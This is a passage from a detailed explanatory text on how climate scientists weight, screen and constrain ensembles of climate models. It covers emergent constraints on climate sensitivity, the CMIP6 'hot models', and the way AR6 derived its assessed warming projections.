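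Five models can be chosen from 34 in 278,256 ways. For central European summers, only 45 of these sets scored best for some choice of α and β. Merrifield and colleagues recommended six of these sets, after requiring that the models come from different families, rank in the top 23 for performance and cover four combinations of more or less warming and drying. For winters in northern Europe, no set met these requirements because some of the most independent or unusual models performed poorly. The researchers then relaxed the performance rule to include the top 31 models, so it excluded almost no models.

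The method makes the user's priorities explicit but does not determine what they should be. Lagos-Castro, Macian-Sorribes and colleagues (2026) consider a similar trade-off for water management in *Towards a balancing performance, uncertainty coverage, and spatial consistency*, and add consistency between places as an aim. A water manager who fears drought would reasonably care more about spread than someone who needs one realistic example for a training exercise.

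### Choosing a policy without averaging

The economist Charles Manski would drop the averaging. *Addressing Partial Identification in Climate Modeling and Policy Analysis* (Manski, Sanstad and DeCanio, 2021) treats the choice between climate models as a problem of partial identification, in which the evidence narrows the possibilities to a set but cannot single out one member. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined* (Manski, 2026) connects this to the philosophers' problem of rival theories that fit the same data. The two retuned versions of the French IPSL model are a good example.

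Under this approach, the planner treats each credible model as possibly right and assigns them no probabilities. For each model, the planner calculates every policy's regret, which is how much worse that policy would turn out than the best policy for that model. The planner then picks the policy whose largest regret is smallest, a rule called minimax regret. In this invented example, costs are percentages of economic output and include both climate damage and the expense of cutting emissions.

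| Policy | Cost if model A is right | Cost if model B is right | Regret under A | Regret under B | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light cuts | 2 | 10 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Medium cuts | 3 | 7 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Deep cuts | 6 | 5 | 4 | 0 | 4 |

Medium cuts have the smallest maximum regret. They also have the lowest average cost if A and B have equal weights. But if another centre submits a copy of B, the average cost becomes 5.7 for medium cuts and 5.3 for deep cuts, so a planner who minimises average cost switches to deep cuts even though the copy adds no new evidence. The copy doesn't change any of the regrets, so minimax regret needs no correction for shared code.

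Manski argues that climate scientists combine models into single forecasts because they think policymakers need them. This criticism is fair for plain averages but less so for the results of Brunner and colleagues, which include a range. The main disagreement is over whether weights can be treated as probabilities. The stand-in tests give some reason to treat them that way for global temperature, where the method was usually reliable, but there is much less reason to do so for regional trends that nearly all the models get wrong.

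Minimax regret also has a drawback, because the most extreme models can determine the choice. Suppose the planner adds a third model, C, under which light, medium and deep cuts would cost 20, 13 and 7. The largest regrets become 13, 6 and 4, so the rule selects deep cuts, however weak the evidence for C. The planner must therefore still judge which models are credible, and can only count each one fully or leave it out.

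## Using observations to narrow the range: emergent constraints

Researchers who weight models by performance have to judge which errors in simulating the past matter for the future. They can test that judgement with an emergent constraint. They look for an observable present-day quantity that correlates with a projected change across an ensemble of models, then use real observations of that quantity to narrow the projection. Climate scientists call the relation emergent because it appears only when they compare many models.

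### The snow case

Snow reflects sunlight, so when warming melts it, the darker ground absorbs more heat and warms further. Albedo is the share of sunlight that a surface reflects, and climate scientists call this process the snow albedo feedback. Its strength differed by a factor of three among the 17 models that Hall and Qu compared in *Using the current seasonal cycle to constrain snow albedo feedback* (2006). They broke it into factors:

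extra sunlight absorbed per degree = incoming sunlight × A × B

A is the change in the whole planet's albedo for a given change at the ground, and B is the fall in ground albedo for each degree of warming. The atmosphere roughly halved the effect of a change at the ground. Most models agreed on A to within 10%, and nearly all the disagreement was in B.

Nobody can yet measure B for long-term warming, but the northern continents warm and lose snow every spring. Hall and Qu divided each model's drop in albedo from April to May by its rise in temperature between the same months, then plotted the result against the model's B under greenhouse warming. The points lay close to a straight line, which accounted for 92% of the variance between models (R² = 0.92). The slope was nearly one, so the spring figure predicted the size of B directly.

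This is persuasive because snow responds quickly to warmer air through the same process, whether the warmth comes from the season or from carbon dioxide. Satellites had already recorded this response in nearly 20 springs. *Emergent constraints on climate sensitivities* (Williamson, Thackeray and colleagues, 2020) shows that the relation has held across CMIP3, CMIP5 and CMIP6.

When Hall and Qu compared the models with satellite data, the feedback was close to the observed range in three models, too weak in eleven and too strong in three. The satellites measured reflected light in a single visible channel, and converting this to total albedo adds an error that they could not quantify. But the weakest models could be right only if the satellite figure for the drop in albedo from April to May were twice the true value.

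Hall and Qu suspected that much of the spread came from the albedo that modellers had assigned to deep snow, and hoped this would be easy to correct. Fourteen years later, Williamson, Thackeray and colleagues still reported a nearly threefold spread. The constraint also helps to narrow only part of the uncertainty, projected warming over northern land, while clouds cause most of the disagreement about ECS.

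### From a scatter plot to a range

Schlund, Lauer and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent constraints on equilibrium climate sensitivity in CMIP5*, set out the usual calculation:

1. For each of M models, calculate the observable x and the future quantity y, such as ECS.
2. Fit a straight line, ŷ = a + bx, by least squares.
3. Measure the scatter of the models around the line: s² = Σ(y − ŷ)² / (M − 2).
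4. Read off ŷ at the value of x observed in the real world.
5. Combine the scatter with the error in the observation.

If the errors are normally distributed and the observation has a standard error σₓ, the variance of the estimate is close to

s² × [1 + 1/M + (x − x̄)² / Σ(xₘ − x̄)²] + b²σₓ²

where x̄ is the average of x across the models. The second and third terms in the square brackets allow for uncertainty in the line itself, which matters most when there are few models or when the observation lies far from their average.

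Suppose the line is ŷ = 1 + 2x, the observation is 1.0 ± 0.1 and the scatter s is 0.5 °C. The best estimate is 3.0 °C. The observational error contributes 2 × 0.1 = 0.2 °C, so without the small-sample terms the uncertainty is √(0.5² + 0.2²) = 0.54 °C. With 16 models, and an observation two standard deviations from the model average, those terms would raise it to 0.61 °C. A better instrument that halved the observational error would only reduce the 0.54 °C to 0.51 °C, because most of the uncertainty comes from the scatter of the models.

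The R² of an emergent constraint limits how much it can narrow the models' spread. Even with a perfect observation, a fraction √(1 − R²) of the original spread remains. This is 28% for the snow relation, and 77% for an R² of 0.4, which is about the highest that Schlund and colleagues found for ECS in CMIP5.

### Tests on new models

Caldwell, Zelinka and Klein (2018), in *Evaluating Emergent Constraints on Equilibrium Climate Sensitivity*, examined 19 published constraints. They wanted to know whether each correlation came from the process that its proposers had named. ECS depends on the forcing and on a sum of feedbacks, so its correlation with an observable x is approximately a sum of parts, one for each process j:

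correlation of x with ECS = Σ (spread in ECS due to j / total spread in ECS) × (correlation of x with j)

If the proposers of a constraint say that it works through low clouds, the low-cloud part of the correlation should dominate. As a rule of thumb, Caldwell and colleagues wanted the main part to be twice as large as any other. They found four constraints credible and three ambiguous. Six were not credible, either because the correlation came from the wrong part or because it changed with the set of models. Another six had no explanation clear enough to test.

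Five of the 19 constraints dated from before CMIP5, so the researchers could test them on models that their proposers had never seen, and four failed. Two of those four came from a 2012 study by John Fasullo and Kevin Trenberth, who had searched CMIP3 for the parts of the tropical atmosphere where humidity correlated best with ECS. In CMIP5, the correlation disappeared in one of their two regions, and in the other it weakened and shifted towards the surface.

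The one remaining constraint, which Evgeny Volodin proposed in 2008, uses the difference in cloud cover between the tropics and the southern mid-latitudes. But it is among the six that lack a clear mechanism, and Caldwell and colleagues called its logic dubious.

Schlund and colleagues then applied 11 constraints published before CMIP6 to the new models. R² fell for ten of them, and one relation changed sign. The constrained ranges widened by 51% on average and the best estimates of ECS rose by 12%. The table shows six of the 11, with ECS in °C and 66% ranges.

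| Observable | R², CMIP5 | R², CMIP6 | ECS, CMIP5 | ECS, CMIP6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response of low-cloud reflectivity to sea temperature | 0.38 | 0.12 | 3.7 ± 0.6 | 4.3 ± 1.1 |
| Large-scale mixing in the lower tropical atmosphere | 0.28 | 0.03 | 3.7 ± 0.6 | 3.8 ± 1.1 |
| Seasonal response of low-cloud cover to sea temperature | 0.05 | 0.62 | 3.4 ± 0.7 | 3.8 ± 0.7 |
| Tropical minus southern cloud cover | 0.38 | 0.18 | 3.7 ± 0.6 | 4.2 ± 1.0 |
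| Rainfall error in the south-east Pacific | 0.33 | below 0.01 | 3.9 ± 0.7 | 3.8 ± 1.1 |
| Variability of global temperature | 0.31 | 0.01 | 3.0 ± 0.7 | 3.7 ± 1.1 |

The first three rows show constraints that Caldwell and colleagues had found credible. In CMIP6 the mixing relation almost disappeared and the reflectivity relation became much weaker, while the seasonal one improved greatly. In CMIP5, however, the seasonal relation's R² fell from 0.38 to 0.05 when Schlund and colleagues added 11 models to those its proposers had used. A relation that depends so much on the choice of models is hard to rely on, even when the latest result is the best.

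Five of the 11 constraints still passed a conventional significance test in CMIP6, compared with eight in CMIP5. Chance alone would produce about 0.5 passes on average, so the constraints still have some skill, though much less than most of the original papers suggested.

### Chance, copies and shared errors

Climate models produce so many variables that some will correlate with ECS by chance. If a researcher tests 1,000 unrelated candidates at the usual 5% level, about 50 will pass. With 16 models, passing takes an R² of only 0.25. The same thing can happen without anyone intending it, when many groups each try a few ideas and publish the ones that work, and outsiders never learn how many attempts there were. Caldwell and colleagues therefore recommend abandoning formal significance tests and requiring a convincing physical explanation.

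Duplicated models make chance correlations more common, because the test assumes every model is independent. Suppose an ensemble of 30 consists of 15 models, each entered twice. With 30 models, the test accepts any R² above 0.13, but with only 15 independent models, chance produces an R² that high nearly 19% of the time. The 1,000 unrelated candidates would then produce about 190 false hits. This example is extreme, but Caldwell and colleagues cite an estimate that a quarter to a half of the CMIP5 models in one analysis were redundant.

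An error common to all the models is harder to detect, because the line can fit perfectly and still give the wrong answer. Suppose that doubling CO₂ produces a forcing of 3.9 W/m², and that all feedbacks except low cloud add up to −1.7 W/m² per degree in every model. The models differ only in their low-cloud feedback, which ranges from 0.2 to 0.8, so their ECS ranges from 2.6 to 4.3 °C. If observations show that the real low-cloud feedback is 0.4, the constraint gives an ECS of 3.0 °C with hardly any scatter. But if the Earth's other feedbacks add up to −2.0, the true ECS is 2.4 °C.

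Thorsten Mauritsen, who had led the tuning of the Hamburg model, made this argument when he refereed the CMIP6 test. In comments reproduced in Schlund's *Reply to Peter Caldwell (Referee)* (2020), he wrote that cloud constraints had succeeded in CMIP5 because low tropical clouds caused most of the spread in ECS. He thought these constraints applied at best to the clouds themselves. Schlund and colleagues adopted this view in their final paper.

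The CMIP6 results fit his explanation. Several highly sensitive CMIP6 models owe their sensitivity partly to clouds over the Southern Ocean, which had mattered less in earlier phases. In *Do Cloud-Based Emergent Constraints on Climate Sensitivity Fail in CMIP6?*, Lutsko (2020) found that the way clouds near Hawaii varied with local temperature was a useful predictor of ECS in 18 CMIP5 models, but that this relation vanished in CMIP6. Lutsko suggests that CMIP6 mixes models that are sensitive because of subtropical clouds with others that are sensitive because of Southern Ocean clouds, so an observation of either region is a poor guide to the whole group.

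Mauritsen also warned that several such studies can agree without adding much confidence, since they may all exploit the same spread between models. Caldwell and colleagues had found 64 significant correlations between pairs of constraints, when about 15 would be expected by chance. Their four credible constraints all involve tropical low clouds and imply a relatively high ECS. When Christopher Bretherton and Caldwell later combined several constraints, they got a high ECS with a narrower range, which Caldwell admitted "seems obvious in retrospect".

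Statisticians can at least allow for errors that models share. Williamson and Sansom (2019), in *How are emergent constraints quantifying uncertainty and what do they leave behind?*, point out that the usual calculation treats the Earth as one more model, so the resulting range is too narrow if the models share even one relevant bias. Their method lets the real relation differ from the one in the models. In the worked example, allowing 0.5 °C for this difference would raise the uncertainty from 0.54 to 0.73 °C. Experts have to choose the size of the allowance, as they do with the factor that Sansom and colleagues use to widen an ensemble's spread.

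### The dispute over temperature variability

Cox, Huntingford and Williamson (2018), in *Emergent constraint on equilibrium climate sensitivity from global temperature variability*, tried to avoid accidental correlations by working out the relation from theory first. They used a very simple climate model in which random weather disturbs the planet's temperature and feedbacks pull it back:

C × (rate of change of T) = Q + λT

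C is the planet's heat capacity, Q is the random disturbance and λ is the feedback parameter. If λ is small, ECS is high and the pull is weak, so temperature swings are larger and last longer. The theory combines the size and persistence of the swings in one number:

Ψ = σ_T / √(−ln α)

Here σ_T is the standard deviation of yearly global temperature around its trend, and α is the correlation between one year and the next. If σ_T is 0.10 °C and α is 0.5, Ψ is 0.12. If α is 0.7, so that warm and cool spells last longer, Ψ is 0.17. The theory then gives

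ECS = √2 × (F / σ_Q) × Ψ

where F is the forcing from doubled carbon dioxide and σ_Q is the typical size of the random disturbance.

Cox and colleagues calculated Ψ for 16 CMIP5 models, one from each centre to limit duplication. To isolate the natural swings, they removed a straight-line trend from every 55-year stretch of data. The slope of the relation between Ψ and ECS was 12.1, close to the theoretical value of 12.2. Williamson and Sansom's version of the fit has an intercept of 1.23 and a scatter of 0.59 °C, and the observed Ψ is 0.13 ± 0.016. The best estimate of ECS is therefore 1.23 + 12.06 × 0.13, or 2.8 °C. Cox and colleagues gave a 66% range of 2.2 to 3.4 °C and put the chance of an ECS above 4 °C at less than 1 in 40.

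The slopes match impressively well, but the formula also makes ECS proportional to Ψ, so the fitted line should pass through zero, and it does not. Gabi Hegerl of the University of Edinburgh raised another doubt in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to new research on climate sensitivity*, asking whether models with realistic variability might contain errors that offset one another.

The most damaging criticism came from Po-Chedley, Proistosescu and colleagues (2018). In *Climate constraint reflects forced signal*, they argued that volcanoes, greenhouse gases and air pollution do not change temperature linearly, so removing a linear trend leaves part of their effect in Ψ. When they repeated the analysis with control runs, which have no such influences, the correlation was still strong, but the fitted line was different, and the 95% range for ECS moved from 1.6–4.0 °C to 2.6–5.4 °C.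 The low upper limit had therefore come mainly from the response to forcing. They also drew 137-year samples from the control runs, to match the length of the observed record, and only about 7% gave a correlation as strong as the published one. Adding six more models to the historical analysis lowered R² from 0.59 to 0.42.

In *Cox et al. reply* (2018), Cox, Williamson and colleagues accepted that their method left some forced change in the data, but argued that this helped to separate the models by sensitivity, because the more sensitive ones respond more strongly if all receive the same forcing. This is a reasonable defence of the correlation but a weaker one of the estimate for the Earth, which also requires the models to have had the same forcing as the real planet, and the cooling from aerosols is uncertain. Critics had also objected that the simple theory leaves out the deep ocean.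 The group answered that Ψ mostly reflects processes lasting a few years, so the relation stays nearly linear in models that include a deep ocean.

In *Testing the assumptions in emergent constraints*, Williamson, Cox and colleagues (2024) found that the correlation fell from 0.66 in 15 CMIP5 models to 0.31 in 33 CMIP6 models, and checked each assumption to see why. The theory assumes that the random disturbance, σ_Q, is unrelated to ECS. The correlation between them was only −0.09 in CMIP5 but −0.58 in CMIP6. The more sensitive CMIP6 models tended to have weaker disturbances, which made their temperature swings smaller and their sensitivity harder to detect.

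When Williamson, Cox and colleagues included σ_Q in the predictor, the relation returned in both ensembles. Some of that improvement is probably circular, because they calculated σ_Q using each model's own λ. They also could not use the relation to produce a new estimate of ECS, because observations of the disturbance are too uncertain. The theory may still be broadly right, but it no longer gives a usable range for ECS.

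### What a sound constraint needs

Supporters of emergent constraints have become stricter about when to use them. Williamson, Thackeray and colleagues ask for a relation that rests on well-founded physics, and an observable that differs between models by much more than its measurement error. Caldwell and colleagues add that the correlation should come mainly from the process proposed to explain it and should still hold in new models.

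The snow constraint does well on all of these checks. Constraints on ECS usually fail at least one, and the two most important checks can give opposite results. Volodin's cloud relation has held through two new generations of models, although it lacks a clear explanation. The mixing relation had a good explanation but broke down in CMIP6. A mechanism can be real and still explain little of the spread in ECS once other processes begin to differ between models.

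For this reason, Schlund and colleagues propose constraining single feedbacks, then combining several of these constraints. This seems the best use of the method, because a researcher can specify and check a mechanism for one kind of cloud far more easily than for the whole climate. However, it doesn't give a quick answer. Caldwell and colleagues note that a constraint on one feedback is of limited use for ECS unless that feedback affects ECS strongly.

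The error in tropical Pacific warming that Simpson and colleagues described in 2025 is particularly concerning because nearly all the models share it and Caldwell and colleagues had identified that region as the most important for differences in ECS. This is a good reason to widen the ranges of the cloud constraints, although it does not prove that the constraints are biased.

Constraints that use past warming avoid part of the problem, because warming reflects all the feedbacks together, and at least one such constraint gave similar results in CMIP5 and CMIP6. However, they depend on assumptions about forcing and natural variability. Cox's group continues to estimate the climate's sensitivity from observations. In 2025 Boardman, Clarke and colleagues used up-to-date data to estimate TCR at 1.81 °C, close to the IPCC's 1.8 °C.

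CMIP7 will provide another set of models for testing the published constraints, although many will descend from models that researchers have already used. Developers may also have read the papers proposing those constraints. If they all tune their models to match a published observable, the models will no longer differ on it, and researchers won't be able to test whether it is related to the models' projections.

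## When some models warm too much: the CMIP6 case

In 2019, as the first CMIP6 results came in, climate scientists found that many of the new models warmed far more than the old ones. Zelinka, Myers and colleagues (2020), in *Causes of Higher Climate Sensitivity in CMIP6 Models*, compared 28 CMIP5 models with the first 27 from CMIP6. ECS ranged from 2.1 to 4.7 °C in CMIP5 and from 1.8 to 5.6 °C in CMIP6, and the average rose from 3.3 to 3.9 °C. When the researchers counted each modelling centre once, the wider spread was statistically significant, but the higher average was not (p = 0.16) and could have been due to chance.

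Scientists soon called the most sensitive models "hot models", meaning that they warm more than other evidence supports. In 2019 it was not obvious that they warmed too much, because the new models were supposed to be better than the old ones. If the most sensitive ones were right, governments would find it much harder to meet the targets of the Paris climate agreement.

### Better clouds, higher sensitivity

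Either a stronger forcing from carbon dioxide or a change in the feedback parameter λ could have raised ECS. Zelinka and colleagues separated the two effects by giving each set of models the other set's average forcing, then the other set's average λ. Changing the forcing moved the average ECS by 0.11 °C, and changing λ moved it by 0.33 °C, out of a total difference of 0.55 °C. The remainder came mostly from how forcing and λ combine in individual models. In CMIP5, the models with the strongest warming feedbacks happened to have weak forcing, which held their ECS down. In CMIP6, such models had about average forcing. *Correlation Between Cloud Adjustments and Cloud Feedbacks Responsible for Larger Range* also attributes the wider spread to this change.

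The change in λ came almost entirely from low clouds outside the tropics. Many of these clouds contain both ice crystals and supercooled droplets, which stay liquid below 0 °C. As the air warms, liquid replaces some of the ice. Clouds with more liquid tend to reflect more sunlight and last longer, which dampens the warming. This effect is strong in models whose clouds start with a lot of ice, because more of it can turn to liquid. CMIP6 clouds start with more liquid on average, and the effect is weaker. Zelinka and colleagues consider this explanation plausible but have not established it rigorously. They estimate that cloud feedbacks outside the tropics add 0.4 °C to average ECS in CMIP6, compared with 0.1 °C in CMIP5.

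In at least one American model, developers had increased the supercooled liquid because satellite observations showed that the model had too little. More realistic clouds can still make a projection worse if the old error was offsetting another. Suppose the Earth's true λ is −1.3 W/m² per degree. In an old model, clouds resist warming too strongly by 0.3, and another feedback amplifies it too much by the same amount. The errors cancel, so with a forcing of 3.9 W/m² the model gives the correct ECS of 3.0 °C. If its developers correct only the clouds, λ becomes −1.0 and ECS rises to 3.9 °C.

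Zelinka and colleagues raised both this possibility and the opposite one, that the improved cloud simulations were right and the Earth really is more sensitive. Cloud physics alone could not show which was correct.

### A fifth or a third

Published estimates of the share of models that are too hot range from under a fifth to over a third, mainly because they use different thresholds. *Emergent constraints on transient climate response (TCR) and equilibrium climate sensitivity (ECS)* (Nijsse, Cox and Williamson, 2020) and *Increased risk of near term global warming* both use the upper limits of the "likely" ranges in the IPCC's 2013 report (AR5). Carbon Brief's *How climate scientists should handle ‘hot models’* (2022), a guest post by Zeke Hausfather and other climate scientists, uses the "very likely" range from the IPCC's sixth report (AR6) and the highest value in CMIP5.

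| Threshold | Share of CMIP6 models above it |
|---|---|
| ECS of 5 °C, top of AR6's very likely range | 18% (Carbon Brief) |
| ECS of the most sensitive CMIP5 model, 4.7 °C | 27% (Carbon Brief); 9 of 27 (Zelinka and colleagues) |
| ECS of 4.5 °C, top of AR5's likely range | 12 of 34 (Nijsse and colleagues); 10 of 27 (Zelinka and colleagues) |
| TCR of 2.5 °C, top of AR5's likely range | 5 of 34 (Nijsse and colleagues); about a fifth (*Increased risk of near term global warming*) |

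The counts also differ because modelling centres were still submitting models. Whichever of these thresholds is used, some of the models counted are related, since two large families supplied many of the highest values.

### Testing the hot models against the past

Total warming since 1850 is a weak test of a model's climate sensitivity, because strong aerosol cooling can hide a high sensitivity. Aerosol cooling levelled off in about 1975, so warming since then is a better test.

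Nijsse and colleagues measured the warming between 1975–1985 and 2009–2019 in 127 runs of 26 CMIP6 models. Using this warming as an emergent constraint, they reached a best estimate for TCR of 1.68 °C, with a likely range of 1.3 to 2.1 °C. Models with a TCR above 2.5 °C or an ECS above 4.5 °C did not fit the record. The same method gave a similar result for CMIP5, which has far fewer sensitive models. *Past warming trend constrains future warming in CMIP6 models* (Tokarska, Stolpe and colleagues, 2020) also found that recent and future warming are correlated in both generations. According to Williamson and colleagues, the two studies' best estimates of TCR range from 1.60 to 1.68 °C, well below the CMIP6 median of 1.95 °C.

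Past warming says less about ECS. With a simple treatment of the ocean, the two measures are related by

ECS = TCR / (1 − e × TCR)

where e represents how strongly the ocean takes up heat, relative to the forcing from doubled carbon dioxide. Its average in the CMIP6 models is 0.24 per degree. A TCR of 1.7 °C then implies an ECS of 2.9 °C, and a TCR of 2.0 °C implies 3.8 °C, so an error of 0.3 °C in one becomes an error of nearly 1 °C in the other. Nijsse and colleagues gave a likely range for ECS of 1.9 to 3.4 °C, but it depended heavily on the years they chose.

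The record also does not exclude every hot model. Two American models, CESM2 and E3SM, have a high ECS, but only CESM2 matches past warming closely. Zelinka and colleagues point out that the stronger cloud feedbacks are concentrated over the Southern Ocean, where the water carries heat down efficiently. The extra sunlight absorbed there may take a long time to warm the surface.

The last ice age provides a test that does not depend on industrial pollution. Ice sheets and low carbon dioxide cooled the planet, and a more sensitive planet would have cooled more. For example, if the ice sheets and low carbon dioxide had reduced the energy balance by 6.5 W/m², a planet with an ECS of 3 °C would have cooled by 5 °C, and one with an ECS of 5 °C by more than 8 °C. Carbon Brief reports that the hot models tested on the ice age had trouble simulating it. Reconstructions of the ice age are uncertain,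 and feedbacks in a cold climate may differ from those in a warm one. But the likely errors differ from those in the thermometer record, so agreement between the two is more persuasive.

### How AR6 separated sensitivity from the models

Earlier IPCC reports mostly used the average and spread of the models as the projection. This worked well enough while the models' sensitivities roughly matched other evidence. In CMIP6 they no longer did, so AR6 needed an estimate of ECS that was not based on the models' average and spread.

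They had one available. Twenty-five scientists had been working on it since a workshop at a German castle in 2015. Sherwood, Webb and colleagues, in *An Assessment of Earth's Climate Sensitivity Using Multiple Lines of Evidence*, published in 2020, combined three kinds of evidence:

- what observations and detailed models show about individual feedbacks, such as clouds
- warming since the nineteenth century
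- ancient climates, both colder and warmer than today's.

For each possible sensitivity, they calculated how probable each line of evidence would be if that value were true, then multiplied those probabilities. Suppose the feedback evidence is half as probable with an ECS of 5 °C as with 3 °C, the historical evidence a third as probable, and the ice-age evidence a quarter as probable. Together, they reduce the odds of 5 °C relative to 3 °C by a factor of 24, although none of them would rule out 5 °C alone.

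This multiplication is valid only if the lines of evidence are independent. Sherwood and colleagues took the size of a feedback from climate models only when they could check the mechanism against other evidence. They still needed models to interpret all three lines, for example to work out how much past warming a given sensitivity should have produced. An error in the models could therefore affect more than one line, and the researchers tested how much such overlaps would matter.

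Their main calculation gave a 66% range of 2.6 to 3.9 °C. With other reasonable assumptions, the range stayed within 2.3 to 4.5 °C. An ECS below 2 °C was hard to reconcile with any of the three lines of evidence, and the strongest evidence against values above 4.5 °C came from the ice age. In 1979 a US panel had proposed 1.5 to 4.5 °C, and AR5 still used that range in 2013. AR6 adopted a likely range of 2.5 to 4 °C, which is half as wide.

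To turn this into temperatures for each decade, AR6 averaged the results of three studies that had adjusted the CMIP6 projections to fit observed warming. It then combined that average with results from an emulator, a very simple climate model set to the assessed sensitivity. The report calls the outcome assessed global warming. For 2100, it is 0.2 to 0.7 °C lower than the plain CMIP6 average, depending on the scenario. That is 15 to 29% less warming measured from 2015–2020, so if the plain average projects another 2 °C, the assessed figure is about 1.4 to 1.7 °C.

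The decision was right given the evidence at the time. However, the adjusted models and the emulator were less independent of each other than they look, because observed warming had shaped both. If something unusual had slowed that warming, both would project too little warming.

### What the assessed projections left out

AR6 provided its assessed projections only as global averages, for surface temperature and sea level. A hydrologist who wants daily rainfall over one river basin needs a complete simulation in which rain, wind and temperature are consistent with one another. Only the climate models supply that, so many researchers kept giving all CMIP6 models equal weight in their averages, including the hot ones.

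The problem was more concentrated in ISIMIP, a project that compares models of climate impacts. *Too Hot To Be True?*, a set of ISIMIP workshop slides, acknowledges that two of the five climate models behind the ISIMIP3b simulations warmed too much. The simulated impacts appeared earlier than in the previous round and were larger by 2100.

Comparisons between model generations also became harder to interpret. *Greater Greenland Ice Sheet contribution to global sea level rise in CMIP6* found 0.6 °C more global warming by 2071–2100 in CMIP6 than in CMIP5 for a similar forcing, and up to 2.2 °C more in the Arctic. Anyone comparing ice loss in the two generations has to separate the effect of better Arctic simulation from that of higher sensitivity.

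Hausfather and co-authors set out two remedies in a *Nature* comment, *Climate simulations* (2022), and in the Carbon Brief article. The simpler one is to drop every model whose TCR lies outside AR6's likely range of 1.4 to 2.2 °C. The average of the remaining models closely follows the assessed warming, and researchers still have full regional data. This screen removes 40% of the models, including some that warm too little. Screening by ECS works about as well but removes 60%.

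The other remedy keeps every model but compares them at the same level of warming rather than in the same year. For example, researchers can study the world at 2 °C above pre-industrial temperatures instead of in 2100. If one model reaches that level in 2040 and another in 2055, they use the years around 2040 from the first and around 2055 from the second. They can then use a hot model's useful results, such as its rainfall patterns, without also adopting its overly rapid warming.

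Planners still need to know when warming will reach 2 °C, and have to take the date from the assessed projections. The method also assumes that how the world reaches 2 °C makes little difference. That is true for most variables, but not for those that respond to the speed of warming or to where air pollution occurs.

### The case for keeping hot models

A model can have the wrong climate sensitivity and still be the best available for a particular region. Carbon Brief gives the example of drought in the North American Southwest, where projections differ widely for reasons largely unrelated to sensitivity. Screening models by transient climate response (TCR) there discards information for almost no benefit.

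Severe outcomes are a stronger reason to keep the hot models. AR6's very likely range for ECS stops at 5 °C, which leaves perhaps a 5% chance of something higher. Someone designing a dam or a nuclear power station would want to know what that world looks like, and only a hot model can simulate it in detail. Hausfather and co-authors agree, but they object to the number of hot models, since 18% of CMIP6 has an ECS above 5 °C. They recommend a screened set for likely outcomes and a separate hot set for studying the risks. This division is sensible if reports on likely outcomes mention the second set, because the screened set has no severe cases and a reader could easily conclude that there are none.

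### Evidence from the energy imbalance

Since AR6, the least sensitive models have also been questioned. NASA's CERES satellite instruments have measured the planet's energy imbalance, N, since the early 2000s, and it has grown faster than in most models. High sensitivity may not explain this faster growth, because Myhre, Hodnebrog and colleagues (2025), in *Observed trend in Earth energy imbalance may provide a constraint*, found no clear relation between a model's ECS and its trend in N.

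They found one when they split N into absorbed sunlight and heat lost to space. From mid-2003 to mid-2024, absorbed sunlight rose by 0.86 W/m² per decade and N by 0.44, so heat loss must have risen by about 0.42. Sensitive models tend to show this pattern. They lose snow, ice and cloud as they warm, so they absorb more sunlight, and their warmer surfaces send more heat to space. Both changes are small in a model with low sensitivity, but the difference between them can be similar to that in a sensitive model, so N alone does little to distinguish the two.

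Every model with an equilibrium climate sensitivity (ECS) of 2.93 °C or less fell outside the observed range. An ECS of 2.5 °C would fit the observations only if the models underestimated the effect of declining air pollution by at least half. Some of the models were also run with observed sea surface temperatures, and the low-sensitivity ones still did not match the observations. The result matters because 2.93 °C is close to AR6's best estimate of 3 °C. It sets no upper limit on ECS, because models with an ECS above 4 °C are scattered widely.

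Gyuleva, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Recent Temperature and Energy Imbalance Trends Point to Higher Estimates*, applied the same split to TCR and compared it with the older method. The temperature trend from 1981 to 2024 gave a TCR of 1.2 to 2.2 °C, and the energy data from 2001 to 2024 gave 1.8 to 3.0 °C. No model matched both sets of observations.

Part of the conflict comes from the Pacific. The eastern tropical Pacific has warmed less than most models simulate, and this pattern favours low cloud and slows global warming. If this was a natural swing, the 2020 constraints underestimate sensitivity because the slowdown was temporary. If the models have the pattern wrong, the constraints may be invalid. In *Accounting for Pacific climate variability increases projected global warming*, Gyuleva and colleagues statistically removed an estimate of natural variability from the warming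 between 1970 and 2022. They found that earlier estimates of future warming based on trends up to 2014 were about 0.3 °C too low, partly because of variability and partly because they missed the rapid warming since.

When the researchers also limited the temperature record to 2001 to 2024, the two kinds of evidence moved closer, with best estimates of 2.0 and 2.4 °C. They proposed a TCR of 1.9 to 2.6 °C, where the two ranges overlap, compared with AR6's very likely range of 1.2 to 2.4 °C. Their argument for raising the lower limit is fairly strong because several kinds of evidence now support it. The upper limit is less certain because it comes from 24 years of temperatures that end with the exceptional heat of 2023 and 2024. The longer record would put it at 2.3 °C. Using the overlap also assumes that a good model should satisfy both constraints, but hardly any model does. A shared error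 in how models connect temperature and energy would undermine the result.

### Other explanations for the trend

Bimpiri, Hocking and Mauritsen (2026), in *Climate models with moderate climate sensitivity best simulate the magnitude*, looked at the average size of Earth's energy imbalance instead of its growth. If the ocean takes up heat in proportion to warming, a more sensitive model has warmed more and has a larger imbalance today. Models with an ECS of 3 to 5 °C agreed best with satellite measurements.

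Most of the 30 models still underestimated the growth in the imbalance. Their imbalance was too large at the start and too small at the end, so its average over the period was about right. Bimpiri and colleagues think this favours natural variability or faulty forcing as the explanation, over a sensitivity that is too low. The Pacific was unusually cool in the early 2000s, and pollution has fallen faster than CMIP6 assumed. The researchers also found that KACE, a Korean model, matched the trend only because its imbalance jumps in 2015, when the historical run ends and the scenario begins. It has almost no trend before or after the jump.

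Ceppi, Wilson Kemsley and colleagues, in *Emerging low-cloud feedback and adjustment in global satellite observations*, tested whether models lack a strong cloud feedback. A decline in low cloud accounts for half the growth in Earth's energy imbalance, 0.22 of the 0.44 W/m² per decade. They attribute about 0.09 of this to cloud feedback and 0.08 to the direct effects of greenhouse gases and aerosols on clouds. Models simulate low-cloud trends of this size, so whatever they are missing is probably elsewhere. The comparison used only a few models, several of them hot, so it cannot show that less sensitive models do equally well.

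None of this makes the hottest models credible again, because the ice-age evidence against an ECS above 4.5 °C does not depend on what the Pacific has done since 1980. But if Gyuleva and colleagues are right, AR6's screen keeps models with a TCR between 1.4 and 1.9 °C that warm too little, and rejects models between 2.2 and 2.6 °C that may be realistic. Studies organised by level of warming are easier to correct, because a revised sensitivity changes when the world reaches 2 °C but leaves most of their findings about a 2 °C world intact.

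## Crop, water and other impact models

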